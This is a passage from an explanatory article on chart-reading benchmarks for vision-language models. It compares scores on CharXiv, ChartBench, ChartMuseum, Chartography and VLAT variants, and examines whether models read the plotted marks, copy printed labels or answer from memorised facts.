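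The proprietary models scored about the same on all three sets, but most of the open models did much worse on both new sets. SPHINX V2 dropped the most, from 63.2 per cent on the original questions to 28.7 per cent on the modified ones. With 174 questions, chance alone could move a score by several points, but not by 34.5.

If the new questions had simply been harder, the proprietary models' scores should have fallen too. SPHINX V2's score dropped on the original charts, so an unfamiliar drawing style can't explain the drop. The model had apparently learned to answer only certain kinds of question about these charts. The comparison doesn't prove that training on DVQA and ChartQA was the cause, because the proprietary models differed from the open ones in other ways.

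Many open models had beaten proprietary ones on the 174 older questions, but proprietary models led on the reasoning questions in CharXiv, the new benchmark that Wang and colleagues built. GPT-4o scored 47.1 per cent, GPT-4V 37.1, and the three Claude 3 models 30 to 32. The best open model, InternVL Chat V1.5, scored 29.2 per cent, and SPHINX V2 scored 16.1. People scored 80.5 per cent.

Some of the failures match gaps in the training data. DVQA and ChartQA don't include figures with several panels, which are common in research papers. On figures with six or more panels, the open models' scores on simple descriptive questions fell by 30 to 50 per cent, and the proprietary models' by 10 to 30 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the open models did worse because they had learned from single charts.

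Another unfamiliar task, which needs no expertise, was to count all the labelled ticks on both axes. People got 92.9 per cent of these questions right, GPT-4o 59.8 per cent and InternVL Chat V1.5 only 5.8 per cent. InternVL barely beat the 5.4 per cent that GPT-4o scored by guessing without seeing the chart.

### Scores in 2026

Those scores come from models that are now old. *Chartography* lists the best results as of July 2026 on three tests that use published charts: 93 per cent on CharXiv, 86 per cent on ChartMuseum and 72 per cent on ChartQAPro. ChartMuseum has 1,162 questions written by researchers. The best model at its release scored about 63 per cent, and people score 93 per cent, according to the ChartMuseum leaderboard. ChartQAPro, the successor to ChartQA, draws on 99 sources and includes dashboards and infographics.

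CharXiv scores have risen further since. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made datasets, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 96.4 per cent on its *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboards. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, this score combines CharXiv's descriptive and reasoning questions. There are four descriptive questions for every reasoning question. Combining the 2024 results in the same ratio gives 77 per cent for GPT-4o, about 90 for people, and 18 for GPT-4o guessing without the charts, so guessing can explain very little of a score of 96.

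Models may also score somewhat higher on CharXiv because they have seen its questions. Wang and colleagues published the answers for 1,000 of its charts in 2024 and kept the rest private to prevent leaks. Mercor uses 5,000 questions, the same number as in the public part. It has also added 150 new tasks, on which the models it lists score 8 to 12 points lower than on the original questions. Mercor describes these tasks only as new and expert-built, so the gap could mean that models have partly learned CharXiv or that the new tasks are harder.

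Chartography was much harder for the models of July 2026. Working professionals wrote its 100 questions about the kinds of chart they use, such as survival curves, wind maps and candlestick charts of share prices, and three other experts checked each question. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 45.0 per cent. By November, the *Chartography* leaderboard had Gemini 4 Argon at 71.6 per cent, GPT-6 Astra at 71 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.3.

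There are reasons not to treat the 45 per cent as a measure of how often models fail on professional charts. Chartography comes from Surge AI, which sells data for training and evaluating models and so benefits when older tests look too easy. More importantly, its researchers kept a question only if at least one leading model had failed it. Suppose experts write 200 questions, all the leading models solve the same 100, and one of these models solves 145 in total, or 72.5 per cent. Once the 100 easy questions are removed, that model solves 45 of the remaining 100, or 45 per cent. Models released later were not used to select the questions, so their improvement may look slightly larger than it is.

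Some of the questions also test professional knowledge. One asks how wide a bed of stones must be below a drainage pipe, for a flow below the range of the relevant curve on the chart. In such cases, engineers use the lowest value on the curve, which gives 30 feet. One model extended the curve beyond its end, made up a formula and answered 44. Its mistake was more in how it used the chart than in how it read the plotted values. Other failures were simple misreadings, such as placing a peak two gridlines too low.

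The table shows seven models that appear on both companies' leaderboards. The second column of scores is for Mercor's 150 new tasks. The two companies used different reasoning settings for some models.

| Model | CharXiv | New tasks | Chartography |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.8 | 85.1 | 71.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.3 | 87.1 | 32.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 95.2 | 86.4 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 82.7 | 31.0 |
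| Qwen 3.8 Max | 94.1 | 82.9 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.1 | 82.9 | 45.0 |

These seven models score within four points of each other on CharXiv but are up to 47 points apart on Chartography. Their order also changes. GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest score on CharXiv and the second-highest on Chartography, while Muse Spark 1.1 is third on CharXiv and last on Chartography. *Chartography* attributes many of the errors that models still make on older chart tests to mistakes in the answer keys.

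None of these tests uses synthetic charts, so they can't show how well current models' scores on synthetic charts carry over. But scores on real charts can carry over poorly too. CharXiv's charts all come from research papers, and graduate students wrote its reasoning questions or chose and adapted them from a language model's suggestions. Yet models that score above 95 per cent on it score anywhere from 24 to 71 per cent on another set of real charts.

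## Do models read the marks or the numbers printed beside them?

According to *Chartography*, CharXiv asks for labelled values, while professional charts typically have no printed number for the quantity someone needs. When every bar has its value printed beside it, a model can answer by reading the numbers and doing arithmetic, without judging any length or position. A blind baseline, which gives the model the question without the image, can't detect this shortcut because the model still needs the image to find the numbers.

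### One question, with and without data labels

A made-up bar chart shows 62 visitors to a museum on Monday, 47 on Tuesday and 35 on Wednesday. The axis runs from 0 to 80, with a tick every 20. The question is "How many more people came on Monday than on Tuesday?"

When the chart has data labels, the model reads "62" above "Monday" and "47" above "Tuesday", then subtracts to get 15. It uses position only to match each number to its day. If someone redrew Monday's bar at half the height but kept the label, the model would still answer 15.

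*Without data labels*, the model has to follow the top of each bar across to the axis. Monday's bar ends just above 60, and Tuesday's ends about a third of the way from 40 to 60. If the model reads them as 63 and 46, each one visitor off, its answer is 17, which falls outside the 5 per cent margin around 15.

Removing the printed numbers from a chart can lower a model's score for two reasons. The model may have been reading the numbers rather than the marks, or the question may have become harder for people too. Human scores on the same charts help tell these apart, as do questions such as "Did more people come on Monday than on Tuesday?", which can be answered without estimating values.

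Reading a printed value is sensible and works on many published charts, so it is as hard to classify as "taller means more". It isn't visual reasoning, though, because the answer stays the same when the bar changes but the printed value doesn't.

### What happens when the labels go

*ChartBench* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2023) is a large generated test built around this problem. In its test set, 76 per cent of the charts have no data labels. It covers 42 kinds of chart and uses more than 200 question templates. In most tasks, a model gets credit only if it both accepts a true statement about the chart and rejects a false one. The false statement uses a value from elsewhere in the same chart, so it isn't absurd. In one task, the model instead gives a number, which must be within 5 per cent of the correct value.

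Xu and colleagues also drew some tables both ways, which allows a direct comparison. These are the percentages of correct answers for two old OpenAI models.

| Task | GPT-4V, labels | GPT-4V, no labels | GPT-4o, labels | GPT-4o, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the type of chart | 92.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Judge a stated value | 72.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| Compare values | 67.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
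| Judge the whole chart, such as its maximum | 72.5 | 37.5 | 87.5 | 60.0 |
| Give a number | 82.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | 32.5 |
| Average | 77.4 | 43.0 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

The averages understate the effect of removing data labels on reading values, because they include tasks that don't need labels, such as recognising a pie chart. When GPT-4V had to give a number, its score fell from 82 per cent to 15 without labels. But GPT-4o compared values no worse without them. Its score rose by 7.5 points, but this is probably a difference of only three questions, since its scores mostly move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions per score. GPT-4o could apparently see which bar was taller but had trouble working out how tall it was.

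GPT-4V scored 7.5 per cent on stated values, well below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on pairs of statements. This is probably because it often gave the same answer to both statements in a pair, as it did for 63 per cent of the value questions in the full test.

Xu and colleagues observe that the performance gap between labelled and unlabelled charts widens as models get better. Weak models couldn't read either kind, so removing the labels barely lowered their scores. But the gap was already smaller for GPT-4o (22 points) than for the weaker GPT-4V (34 points).

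ChartBench has no human scores for comparison, but the test in *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* does. It has 2,453 questions that ask for a value from a chart without data labels, and 2,101 of them are about synthetic charts. Answers have to be within 2 per cent. People got 78.6 per cent right, Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a small open-weight model) 66.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.3 and GPT-4o 21.7. The researchers chose the 2 per cent margin because people's estimates had consistently fallen within it, but on the test more than a fifth did not. So some of the drop on ChartBench is probably due to the difficulty of estimating values. That difficulty can't explain most of GPT-4o's errors, since people got more than three times as many answers right on the same charts.

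Reasoning in words didn't reliably help. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 66.3 when it answered directly, but 60.7 when the researchers asked it to work step by step. A version they had trained to reason about axes and scales scored 67.1, barely more than the original model's score for direct answers.

### Noise is easy, missing numbers are not

In *ChartR*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared removing data labels with other kinds of damage. They made four altered copies of each of 200 charts: one blurred, one with random pixel noise, one with watermarks of random text, and one without printed values but with the axes and marks intact. They conclude that models perform much worse on altered charts and rely on text more than on "true visual understanding".

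The results for four fairly recent models support a narrower conclusion. The table shows accuracy on the main question about each chart, allowing a 5 per cent margin of error for numerical answers.

| Model | Original | Noise | Blur | Watermark | No printed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.0 | 71.5 | 72.5 | 74.0 | 46.0 |
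| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.5 | 57.5 | 62.0 | 55.0 | 38.0 |

Adding noise, blur or a watermark never lowered a model's score by more than five points, and several scores went up. Removing the printed values lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 46 points, to about half of what it had been.

GPT-5-mini lost only 4.5 points when the printed numbers were removed. It had exactly the same score as Gemini on the original charts, so a test with data labels would not have revealed that Gemini depended on them much more. This is one model on 200 charts, but it is enough to show that not all vision-language models depend heavily on labels.

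Chen and colleagues also split each main question into 4 to 10 smaller ones to find where mistakes start. In the two models they analysed in most detail, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mistakes most often started with misreading a value. They estimate that supplying the correct values would fix 70 to 95 per cent of these models' later errors in tasks such as calculation and comparison.

### Questions that printed text can't answer

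*ChartMuseum* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) leaves the labels in place and sorts questions by the kind of reasoning needed to answer them. Reading "37%" off a slice of a pie chart counts as textual reasoning, even though the text is part of an image. Seeing that two variables in a scatter plot are closely related counts as visual reasoning, because nobody would do it by writing out all the points.

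One experiment tested how well Claude 3.7 Sonnet could answer ChartQA questions without seeing the chart. Claude first listed all the text in each chart, along with the colours, without estimating any values or knowing the question. It then answered the questions from its list, with no image. It scored 74.1 per cent, against 87.4 with the image. A model could therefore get most of its ChartQA score without the marks, though this doesn't prove that Claude ignores them when it has the image. On ChartMuseum, Claude scored 15.2 per cent from the list and 61.3 with the image.

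When ChartMuseum was released in 2025, people scored 93.0 per cent on it and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63.0 per cent. Gemini got 87.8 per cent of the textual questions right but only 53.3 per cent of the visual ones. People got 56 of the 57 visual questions they tried right, which suggests that the visual questions were not simply harder. The human figures come from a sample of 100 questions and count the majority answer of three people, which hides individual mistakes. By July 2026, the best model score had risen to 86 per cent.

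Imprecise estimates can't explain Gemini's low visual score on ChartMuseum, because Tang and colleagues avoided questions that ask for a value that isn't printed on the chart. They asked for comparisons instead, with at least four possible answers. Models rank differently on ChartMuseum than on tests that ask for a number. GPT-4o got 31.8 per cent of ChartMuseum's visual questions right and Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 19.4 per cent, although Qwen had estimated values to within 2 per cent three times as often as GPT-4o.

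The models sometimes chose a poor method. Tang and colleagues examined 50 of Claude's errors and found that in 16 per cent, Claude had failed to find the visual way to answer the question, often trying to work out exact values instead or giving up. Gemini made a few similar mistakes, estimating the values of bars when it only had to compare their sizes.

### Same data, new drawing

A test can also keep the data and the question fixed and change how the chart looks. In *Unraveling the Truth*, Mukhopadhyay, Qidwai and colleagues (2024) used Matplotlib to draw charts from ChartQA's data tables in 75 styles, then had people check that each question was still answerable. The scores below are each out of 100 simple questions, mostly about a single value, on charts with several data series.

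| Version of the chart | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original published chart | 94 | 89 |
| Redrawn with values printed | 86 | 90 |
| Redrawn plainly | 67 | 43 |
| Different font | 67 | 49 |
| Random colours | 66 | 45 |
| Logarithmic axis | 38 | 41 |
| Horizontal stacked bars | 30 | 20 |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe this as a lack of robustness to changes in appearance, but most of GPT-4o's drop in score came from the missing printed values. It did as well on redrawn charts with printed values as on the originals, and scored 47 points lower on redrawn charts without them. Adding new fonts and colours to the plain redraw made no difference beyond what chance could produce in 100 questions. Stacking the bars did make a difference, but it also makes values harder for people to read, since most segments don't start at zero.

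Guessing explains almost none of these scores. When the researchers replaced the charts with blank images, GPT-4o got at most 3 of 100 questions right in any category, and Gemini got none right. However, models may decline to answer when they notice that the image is blank.

These are accuracies for each style, so they don't measure how often a model gives the same answer to the same question across styles. A model could score 50 per cent on two styles by getting a different half of the questions right each time.

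Later robustness tests put more weight on damage to the image. *CHAOS* (2025) applies 5 alterations to text and 10 to the image as a whole, each at three levels of severity. *Losing the Plot* (2025) uses 1,500 corrupted or partly hidden charts and finds that models make up values and misread trends. If the relevant bar is hidden, no reader can recover its value, so such a chart tests whether the model notices that something is missing. By contrast, redrawing a chart loses only the precision that printed values give. Jiang and colleagues go further and change the data.

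### Does turning a chart into a table count as reading it?

Some systems answer from a text version of the chart instead of the picture. *DePlot* (Liu and Eisenschlos, 2022) trains a model to turn a chart into a text table, then gives the table to a language model with the question and one worked example. On ChartQA's human-written questions, this beat the best earlier model, which had trained on thousands of examples, by 29.4 per cent.

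Liu, Piccinno and colleagues (2023) give a reason in *MATCHA* to count recovering a chart's underlying table and drawing code as reading the chart. A model has to find the visual patterns in the image, group them and extract the information, which they argue takes all the skills of understanding a chart. They trained a model on this task, along with arithmetic and other tasks, and then to answer questions straight from the image. It scored 64.2 per cent on ChartQA, more than the 61.8 per cent VisionTaPas scored when given the correct tables. Better arithmetic may account for part of the difference.

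Kahou and colleagues, by contrast, built FigureQA to encourage judging a figure by eye, without reconstructing its data. Judging by eye can also be more accurate. If two neighbouring bars have values of 62 and 60, a person can see which is taller, but a system that first estimates each value, with independent errors of about 2 (one standard deviation), will put them in the wrong order 24 per cent of the time. For a sum or an average, though, writing down the numbers is the natural method for people too.

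A table also leaves out some of what a chart shows. It doesn't identify the "rightmost light blue bar" unless someone adds the colours and positions, and it can't show where two contour lines meet. *Chartography* calls recovering the table useful but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for its professional charts.

Whether using a table bypasses visual reasoning depends on where the table's numbers come from. If a system estimates them from the heights of the bars, its answer changes when the bars change, which is visual reasoning even if a person would do it differently. If it copies them from data labels, it is reading text. The same system can do both, depending on the chart, so its score on labelled charts can't show which skill it has. Liu and colleagues randomized whether the numbers were printed on their training charts, so they seem to have wanted their model to do both.

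### Do models make the mistakes people make?

If models and people read charts in similar ways, they should find the same questions hard. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) checked this with 851 questions from six tests, five designed for people and one a sample of ChartQA. Eight models answered every question ten times, and GPT-4V performed best.

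For each question, Verma and colleagues calculated the share of people who answered correctly and the share of a model's attempts that were correct. They then correlated the two shares across all the questions in a test. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's accuracy rose and fell from question to question exactly in line with people's. To see how high a model could reasonably score, they split the people into random halves and correlated the halves with each other, which gave 0.89 to 1.00. The closest model reached between 0.21 and 0.63, depending on the test.

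On the ChartQA sample, GPT-4V was 6 points less accurate than people when only answers in a valid format were counted, a gap that chance could explain. But it often got different questions wrong. Its errors had a correlation of 0.43 with people's errors, compared with 0.89 between the errors of one half of the people and those of the other half.

People and GPT-4V agreed much more closely when results were averaged over broad kinds of task, such as finding a value or judging a trend. The correlation was 0.94, although it rests on just six averages. *Do MLLMs See What We See?* (2026) also finds that models make some errors, such as misjudging a colour against its scale, that it likens to the trouble people have decoding charts.

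Verma and colleagues suggest that printed annotations influence models more than people, which would fit the results on data labels, but they say this still needs a direct comparison. Their models are also old. They note that newer ones, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, solve many complex chart tasks, but that accuracy alone doesn't show whether they solve them the way people do.

### When the designer decides what to print

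The designer of a generated test can choose whether to print data labels on the charts. If every chart has labels, the score depends mostly on reading text and doing arithmetic, and a model like Gemini 2.5 Flash will look as good as one that can judge the bars. If no chart has them, the score also depends on how precisely a model estimates values. The designer can draw every chart both ways and report two scores, while someone who collects published charts has to use them as they are or redraw them.

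Even with the labels turned off, a model can often copy a DVQA bar's value from the axis. This does test reading, because the model has to look at the bar to choose the right tick, but it seldom has to estimate a value between ticks.

The designer must then decide how close an estimate has to be, and one percentage doesn't suit every question. ChartBench leaves out numerical questions about years, because a 5 per cent margin around 2015 would accept any year from 1915 to 2115. *Chartography* has experts set the accepted range for each question according to how precisely the chart can be read. A wind map with widely spaced contours might only show that a speed is between 140 and 150 miles per hour, while a growth chart with fine gridlines can be read to within half a centimetre.

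A generator can also produce charts with no text. Before they built ChartMuseum, Tang and colleagues generated such charts and asked 13 kinds of question about them, such as which of several histograms have a long tail to the left. Each image had three to nine plots, in separate panels or overlaid. On the histograms, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell steadily as the number of plots grew, while people's accuracy hardly changed.

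## Do familiar data let models answer from memory?

A model can answer some questions about an accurate chart of national populations from memory, which it couldn't do if the chart had no text. If the bars stand for China, Norway, Portugal, Ghana and New Zealand, a model can name the largest country without looking at them. Adding more accurate charts to the test doesn't help, because the model may know those facts too. The strongest argument for random data is that it prevents this. When a program picks the heights at random, the real populations no longer predict the answer, and a model has to use the chart to do better than chance.

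A blind baseline can't show whether a model used its memory or the chart when it had both.

### Two verdicts on GPT-4

An early disagreement about whether models answer from memory concerned the Visualization Literacy Assessment Test (VLAT), which has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 types of chart. The test was designed for people and used real data, such as oil prices in 2015, internet speeds in Asian countries and smartphone makers' market shares. People answered 65.5 per cent of the questions correctly on average. The official score subtracts a penalty for wrong answers so that random guessing earns zero on average, and people's mean score on that scale is 28.82 out of 53.

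Bendeck and Stasko (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the GPT-4 Multimodal Language Model on Visualization Literacy*, gave GPT-4 the visualization literacy test VLAT three times and counted an answer as correct only if it was correct every time. GPT-4 scored 19.67, around the 16th percentile of people. It found the highest or lowest value in 8 of 12 questions but looked up a value correctly in only 3 of 13. To test whether memory had helped, Bendeck and Stasko made 12 new charts with original and artificial data and wrote 53 new questions. GPT-4 performed similarly and struggled with the same types of question, so they saw "little evidence" that prior knowledge had helped it.

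Hong, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?*, reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-4 and an early version of Google's Gemini. They redrew the VLAT charts with random values, adjusted some to keep a visible trend, and made sure every correct answer differed from the original. They also left out data labels, because in a pilot the models had copied labels that didn't match the bars. Each model answered each question 120 times, with the options in varying order.

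GPT-4 beat random guessing on only 25 of the 53 questions. It averaged 22 per cent on the 12 questions about the highest or lowest value, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Bendeck and Stasko had found it fairly good at such questions. Hong and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had done well on the original charts because it was answering from memory.

GPT-4 was right at most 2 per cent of the time on 15 of the 53 questions, far less often than if it had guessed, so it must have kept choosing wrong options. People who took the original VLAT all answered correctly whether Lenovo had a larger market share than Samsung. GPT-4 got this true-or-false question wrong every time on the redrawn chart, as it would if it answered from its training data about the two companies instead of from the chart.

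But a score near zero doesn't prove that a model answered from memory, because very low scores also occurred where there was no fact to recall. Both models scored zero when asked for the height of the person who stood out most in a scatter plot of 85 men. On a histogram of taxi ratings, GPT-4 picked the most common range only 6 per cent of the time. When Hong and colleagues asked the same question without options, GPT-4 gave a number in the right range all 120 times. One possible reason for the difference is that a number on the edge of two ranges counts as right when a model writes it out, but could lead it to pick the neighbouring range from a list.

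Hiding the names gives better evidence. For 40 of the questions, Hong and colleagues replaced names in the charts, such as those of cities and political parties, with labels like "City N" or "Party A". GPT-4's accuracy rose from 30.90 to 41.96 per cent, and from 4.17 to 36.81 per cent on a chart of party approval ratings. The plotted marks hadn't changed, so the names had been lowering GPT-4's score. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about four points.

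Random guessing would get about 32 per cent of those 40 questions right. GPT-4 did no better than that when the charts included the names, and only about 10 points better when they didn't. It did rely on prior knowledge, but it also read the charts poorly. Hong and colleagues found that adding the chart clearly improved GPT-4's accuracy in only 18 of 49 combinations of chart and task. They take this as a sign that it mostly used prior knowledge, but a model that can't read the charts would produce the same result.

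This helps reconcile the two verdicts. A model that reads charts poorly can score badly on both true and artificial data, as GPT-4 did for Bendeck and Stasko. They don't say that their new charts contradicted known facts, whereas Hong and colleagues changed every answer, so a model that gave the original answer was always wrong.

### Right about the chart, right about the world

Lee and colleagues argue that the disagreement arose because a single accuracy score combines whether an answer matches the chart with whether it matches the facts. Their population example shows the four combinations.

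| Taller bar | Model's answer | Matches the chart | Matches the facts | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | China | Yes | Yes | Reading, memory or both |
| China | South Korea | No | No | Misreading, a false belief or both |
| South Korea | South Korea | Yes | No | The model followed the chart |
| South Korea | China | No | Yes | The model misread the chart, or read it and preferred the fact |

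Lee and colleagues tested 15 models on three versions of the test. VLAT uses true data, and reVLAT, by Hong and colleagues, uses random data. Lee and colleagues designed the third version, CVLAT, with charts that contradict well-known facts about subjects such as economics and nature. CVLAT has 48 questions because they dropped the five about spotting clusters and outliers. The options include the answer the chart shows, the answer that is true in the world, and "Omit" for a model that is unsure.

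On VLAT, eight of the models scored above the human average of 65.5 per cent, but most did worse on random data. The table shows five of them under two sets of instructions. In the "letter only" columns, the models had to reply with only an option's letter. In the "explained" columns, they first described where they had looked and which values they had found.

| Model | VLAT, letter only | reVLAT, letter only | VLAT, explained | reVLAT, explained |
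|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 99.73 | 93.29 | 98.79 | 93.21 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 94.87 | 88.52 | 94.70 | 90.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.09 | 66.19 | 93.85 | 87.97 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.22 | 38.79 | 67.41 | 65.14 |
| Grok-4.20 | 37.89 | 37.66 | 74.95 | 70.77 |

GPT-5.5 scores 14 points lower on reVLAT than on VLAT, a difference of about seven questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro scores six points lower, or between three and four questions. Memory may not account for all of either drop, because changing the data also changes how hard a chart is to read. For example, two bars may end up closer together, or a value may fall between gridlines. Lee and colleagues give no human scores for reVLAT, so we can't tell how much harder it is.

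The drop also fails to measure how much a model relies on memory. Grok-4.20 had the smallest drop, at 0.23 points, but relied on memory the most of all 15 models on CVLAT's contradictory charts.

### When the chart contradicts the facts

Lee and colleagues ran two controls with the CVLAT questions to distinguish misreading from a preference for facts. In the first, they kept the false chart but replaced the names with neutral placeholders to measure how well the model can read the chart. In the second, they asked the question without the chart to measure how often the model knows the fact.

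They then corrected each score for guessing. For a single question, let S be the share of attempts in which the model picks the answer of interest, W the share in which it picks one of the distractors, and D the number of distractors. The corrected score is

score = max(0, S − W/D).

On CVLAT itself, this gives a chart score V and a fact score F. The chart's answer and the known fact both count as answers of interest there, so neither is a distractor for the other. The controls give a reading score V₀, from the chart without names, and a knowledge score F₀, from the question alone. Dividing by these adjusts for what the model can read and what it knows:

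VF = V / V₀ and FA = F / F₀.

The *visual-factual reliance index* compares the two:

index = (VF − FA) / (VF + FA).

The index runs from −1, for a model whose answers always match the fact, to +1, for one whose answers always match the chart. Lee and colleagues add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and average the index over all 48 questions.

In a made-up example, a question's options are the chart's answer, the known fact and three distractors. The model picks the chart's answer in 60 per cent of attempts, the fact in 25 per cent and a distractor in 15 per cent. Then V = 0.60 − 0.15/3 = 0.55 and F = 0.25 − 0.15/3 = 0.20. Without the names, it picks the chart's answer 90 per cent of the time and one of four wrong options the other 10 per cent, so V₀ = 0.90 − 0.10/4 = 0.875. Without the chart, it picks the fact 80 per cent of the time, so F₀ = 0.80 − 0.20/4 =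 0.75. That gives VF = 0.63, FA = 0.27 and an index of about +0.40. The model follows the chart more than the known fact, but the names still make it miss many answers that it could have read correctly.

The next table gives the results for six of the models, as percentages of attempts before the correction for guessing.

| Model | Chart's answer, names hidden | Known fact, no chart | Chart's answer, names shown | Known fact, names shown | Index |
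|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 94.25 | 88.87 | 90.80 | 6.11 | +0.89 |
| Claude-Opus-4.7 | 91.70 | 83.21 | 79.44 | 13.65 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.26 | 84.70 | 49.01 | 38.33 | +0.25 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 72.03 | 84.83 | 33.25 | 54.18 | −0.11 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.06 | 62.81 | 38.12 | 50.68 | −0.50 |
| Grok-4.20 | 35.83 | 57.64 | 17.45 | 57.76 | −0.59 |

Gemini-3.1-Pro followed the chart 90.80 per cent of the time, almost as often as when the names were hidden. Grok-4.20 chose the known fact about as often with the chart (57.76 per cent) as without it (57.64 per cent).

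Nine of the 15 models had a positive index and six had a negative one, but 48 questions are too few to classify every model. Only four clearly leaned toward the chart and five clearly toward the facts. GPT-5.5's index, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from −0.01 to +0.50.

The index is least reliable for models that read charts poorly. If a model never finds the chart's answer when the names are hidden but picks it a few times when they are shown, the formula divides by almost zero and the index for that question jumps to nearly +1. Grok-4.3 found the chart's answer in only a third of attempts with the names hidden, yet its average VF was above 1, which would imply that showing the names improved its reading. For such models, the plain percentages are more informative.

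Lee and colleagues also gave CVLAT to 30 people, without telling them that the data were false. People chose the chart's answer 60.76 per cent of the time and the known fact 13.26 per cent of the time, and all 30 had a positive index. Some may have followed the chart because they didn't know the fact, and their index doesn't adjust for this because they didn't take the version without charts. Still, models such as Grok-4.20 chose the known fact far more often than people.

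### How random data can understate skill

A model that scores 50 per cent on charts with random data and real names may be able to read many more than half of them. For some of its wrong answers, it may have read the chart correctly but answered with a fact from memory instead.

A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model reads 75 per cent of charts correctly, knows 80 per cent of the relevant facts, and uses them when it can't read the chart. On true charts, it scores

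0.75 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.95.

Now suppose the charts contradict the facts, and in 40 per cent of the cases where the model has read the chart correctly, it gives the known fact instead. Ignoring lucky guesses, it scores

0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45.

With the same reading skill, a model scores 95 per cent on one test and 45 per cent on the other. Random data usually fall between these cases because a random value sometimes agrees with the facts. Also, some charts, such as one of the heights and weights of 85 unnamed men, have no known facts to compare with.

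In the CVLAT results, GPT-5.5 picked the answer shown in the chart 75 per cent of the time with the names hidden and 49 per cent with the names shown on otherwise identical charts. Showing the names can also distort comparisons between models. With the names hidden, Llama4-Maverick read the charts far better than Qwen3-VL-8B, at 72.0 against 46.2 per cent, but with the names shown the two were almost level, at 33.3 and 32.6 per cent.

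Whether such a model deserves credit depends on what the test is for. A model that reads the bars and then answers from memory can read charts but isn't using that skill. Its answer won't change when the bars do, which is a serious fault in a chart-reading tool. However, "Which country has a larger population?" is a question about the world, and "China" is the true answer. Someone who noticed that the chart was wrong might reasonably say so, but a multiple-choice test doesn't let a model explain this.

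To see how much the instructions matter, Lee and colleagues told the models to treat the chart as the truth even where it contradicted known facts. Twelve of the 15 models then shifted clearly towards the chart's answers. Qwen3-VL-32B's index rose from −0.50 to +0.60, so it had been able to follow many of the charts it had ignored. Both Grok models still favoured the known facts. GPT-5.5 didn't improve overall, and it got much worse on a question about whether IBM's revenue in a certain quarter was larger than Facebook's. It followed the chart 97 per cent of the time under the ordinary instructions, but only 29 per cent of the time when told to trust the chart. Lee and colleagues have no firm explanation for this drop.

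### Quick answers rely more on memory

Lee and colleagues ran all of these models at their lowest reasoning setting so that results would vary little from run to run. For most of the commercial models, that meant no reasoning before the answer. Gemini-3.1-Pro, which had the best results, may have had more chance to reason because its lowest setting was "low" rather than off. On CVLAT, the models were also told to reply with only a letter. Models might behave differently if they worked through the chart before answering.

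There are signs that models rely less on memory when they explain their answers. When GPT-5.5 did so, its drop from VLAT to reVLAT shrank from 13.9 to 5.9 points. The average drop for the seven open-weight models shrank from 7.7 to 1.8. CVLAT had no condition that asked for explanations, but one of its results is consistent with this. When Lee and colleagues told Qwen3-VL-32B to prefer known facts, it followed the chart more often than before. Its typical reply also grew from 7 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 212, and usually began by describing the chart. Lee and colleagues think that writing at length made the model attend to values it had otherwise skipped, though they call this evidence suggestive.

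*Charts-of-Thought* (Das, Tarun and Mueller, 2025) prompts models to list the values in a chart, put them in a table, sort them, check them against the chart, and answer only from the checked table. On a modified VLAT with random data, this raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 39.89 to 49.44 and GPT-4.5's from 23.50 to 35.67, on a scale where people average 28.82.

If the models had still been relying on memory, they should have done better on the original charts. Das and colleagues write that models did slightly better there, but their results show this only for Claude, which scored 50.17 on the original version and 49.44 on the modified one. GPT-4.5 did slightly worse on the original, and Gemini 2.0 scored 33.50 on the original against 42.78 on the modified version, a nine-point gap that familiarity with the data can hardly explain. Either the two sets of charts differ in difficulty or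 the scores vary a lot by chance, and in both cases a small gap between true and random data is weak evidence about memory.

### Recent models on new charts

In June 2026, some of the researchers who had found GPT-4 weak reported much higher scores for newer models. Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, made another modified VLAT with new charts and questions, and kept the answers private during testing. Gemini 3 Flash got 93.68 per cent right, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.12 and Claude Opus 4.5 79.94. Claude's score is too low because it tended to discuss every option before choosing one, and the script that extracted its answers marked some correct replies as wrong.

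Gemini and GPT-5.2 each clearly beat people, or scored 100 per cent, on 47 of the 53 questions. The human scores come from the original charts, so the comparison isn't exact, but the improvement since GPT-4 is too large for a difference in charts to explain.

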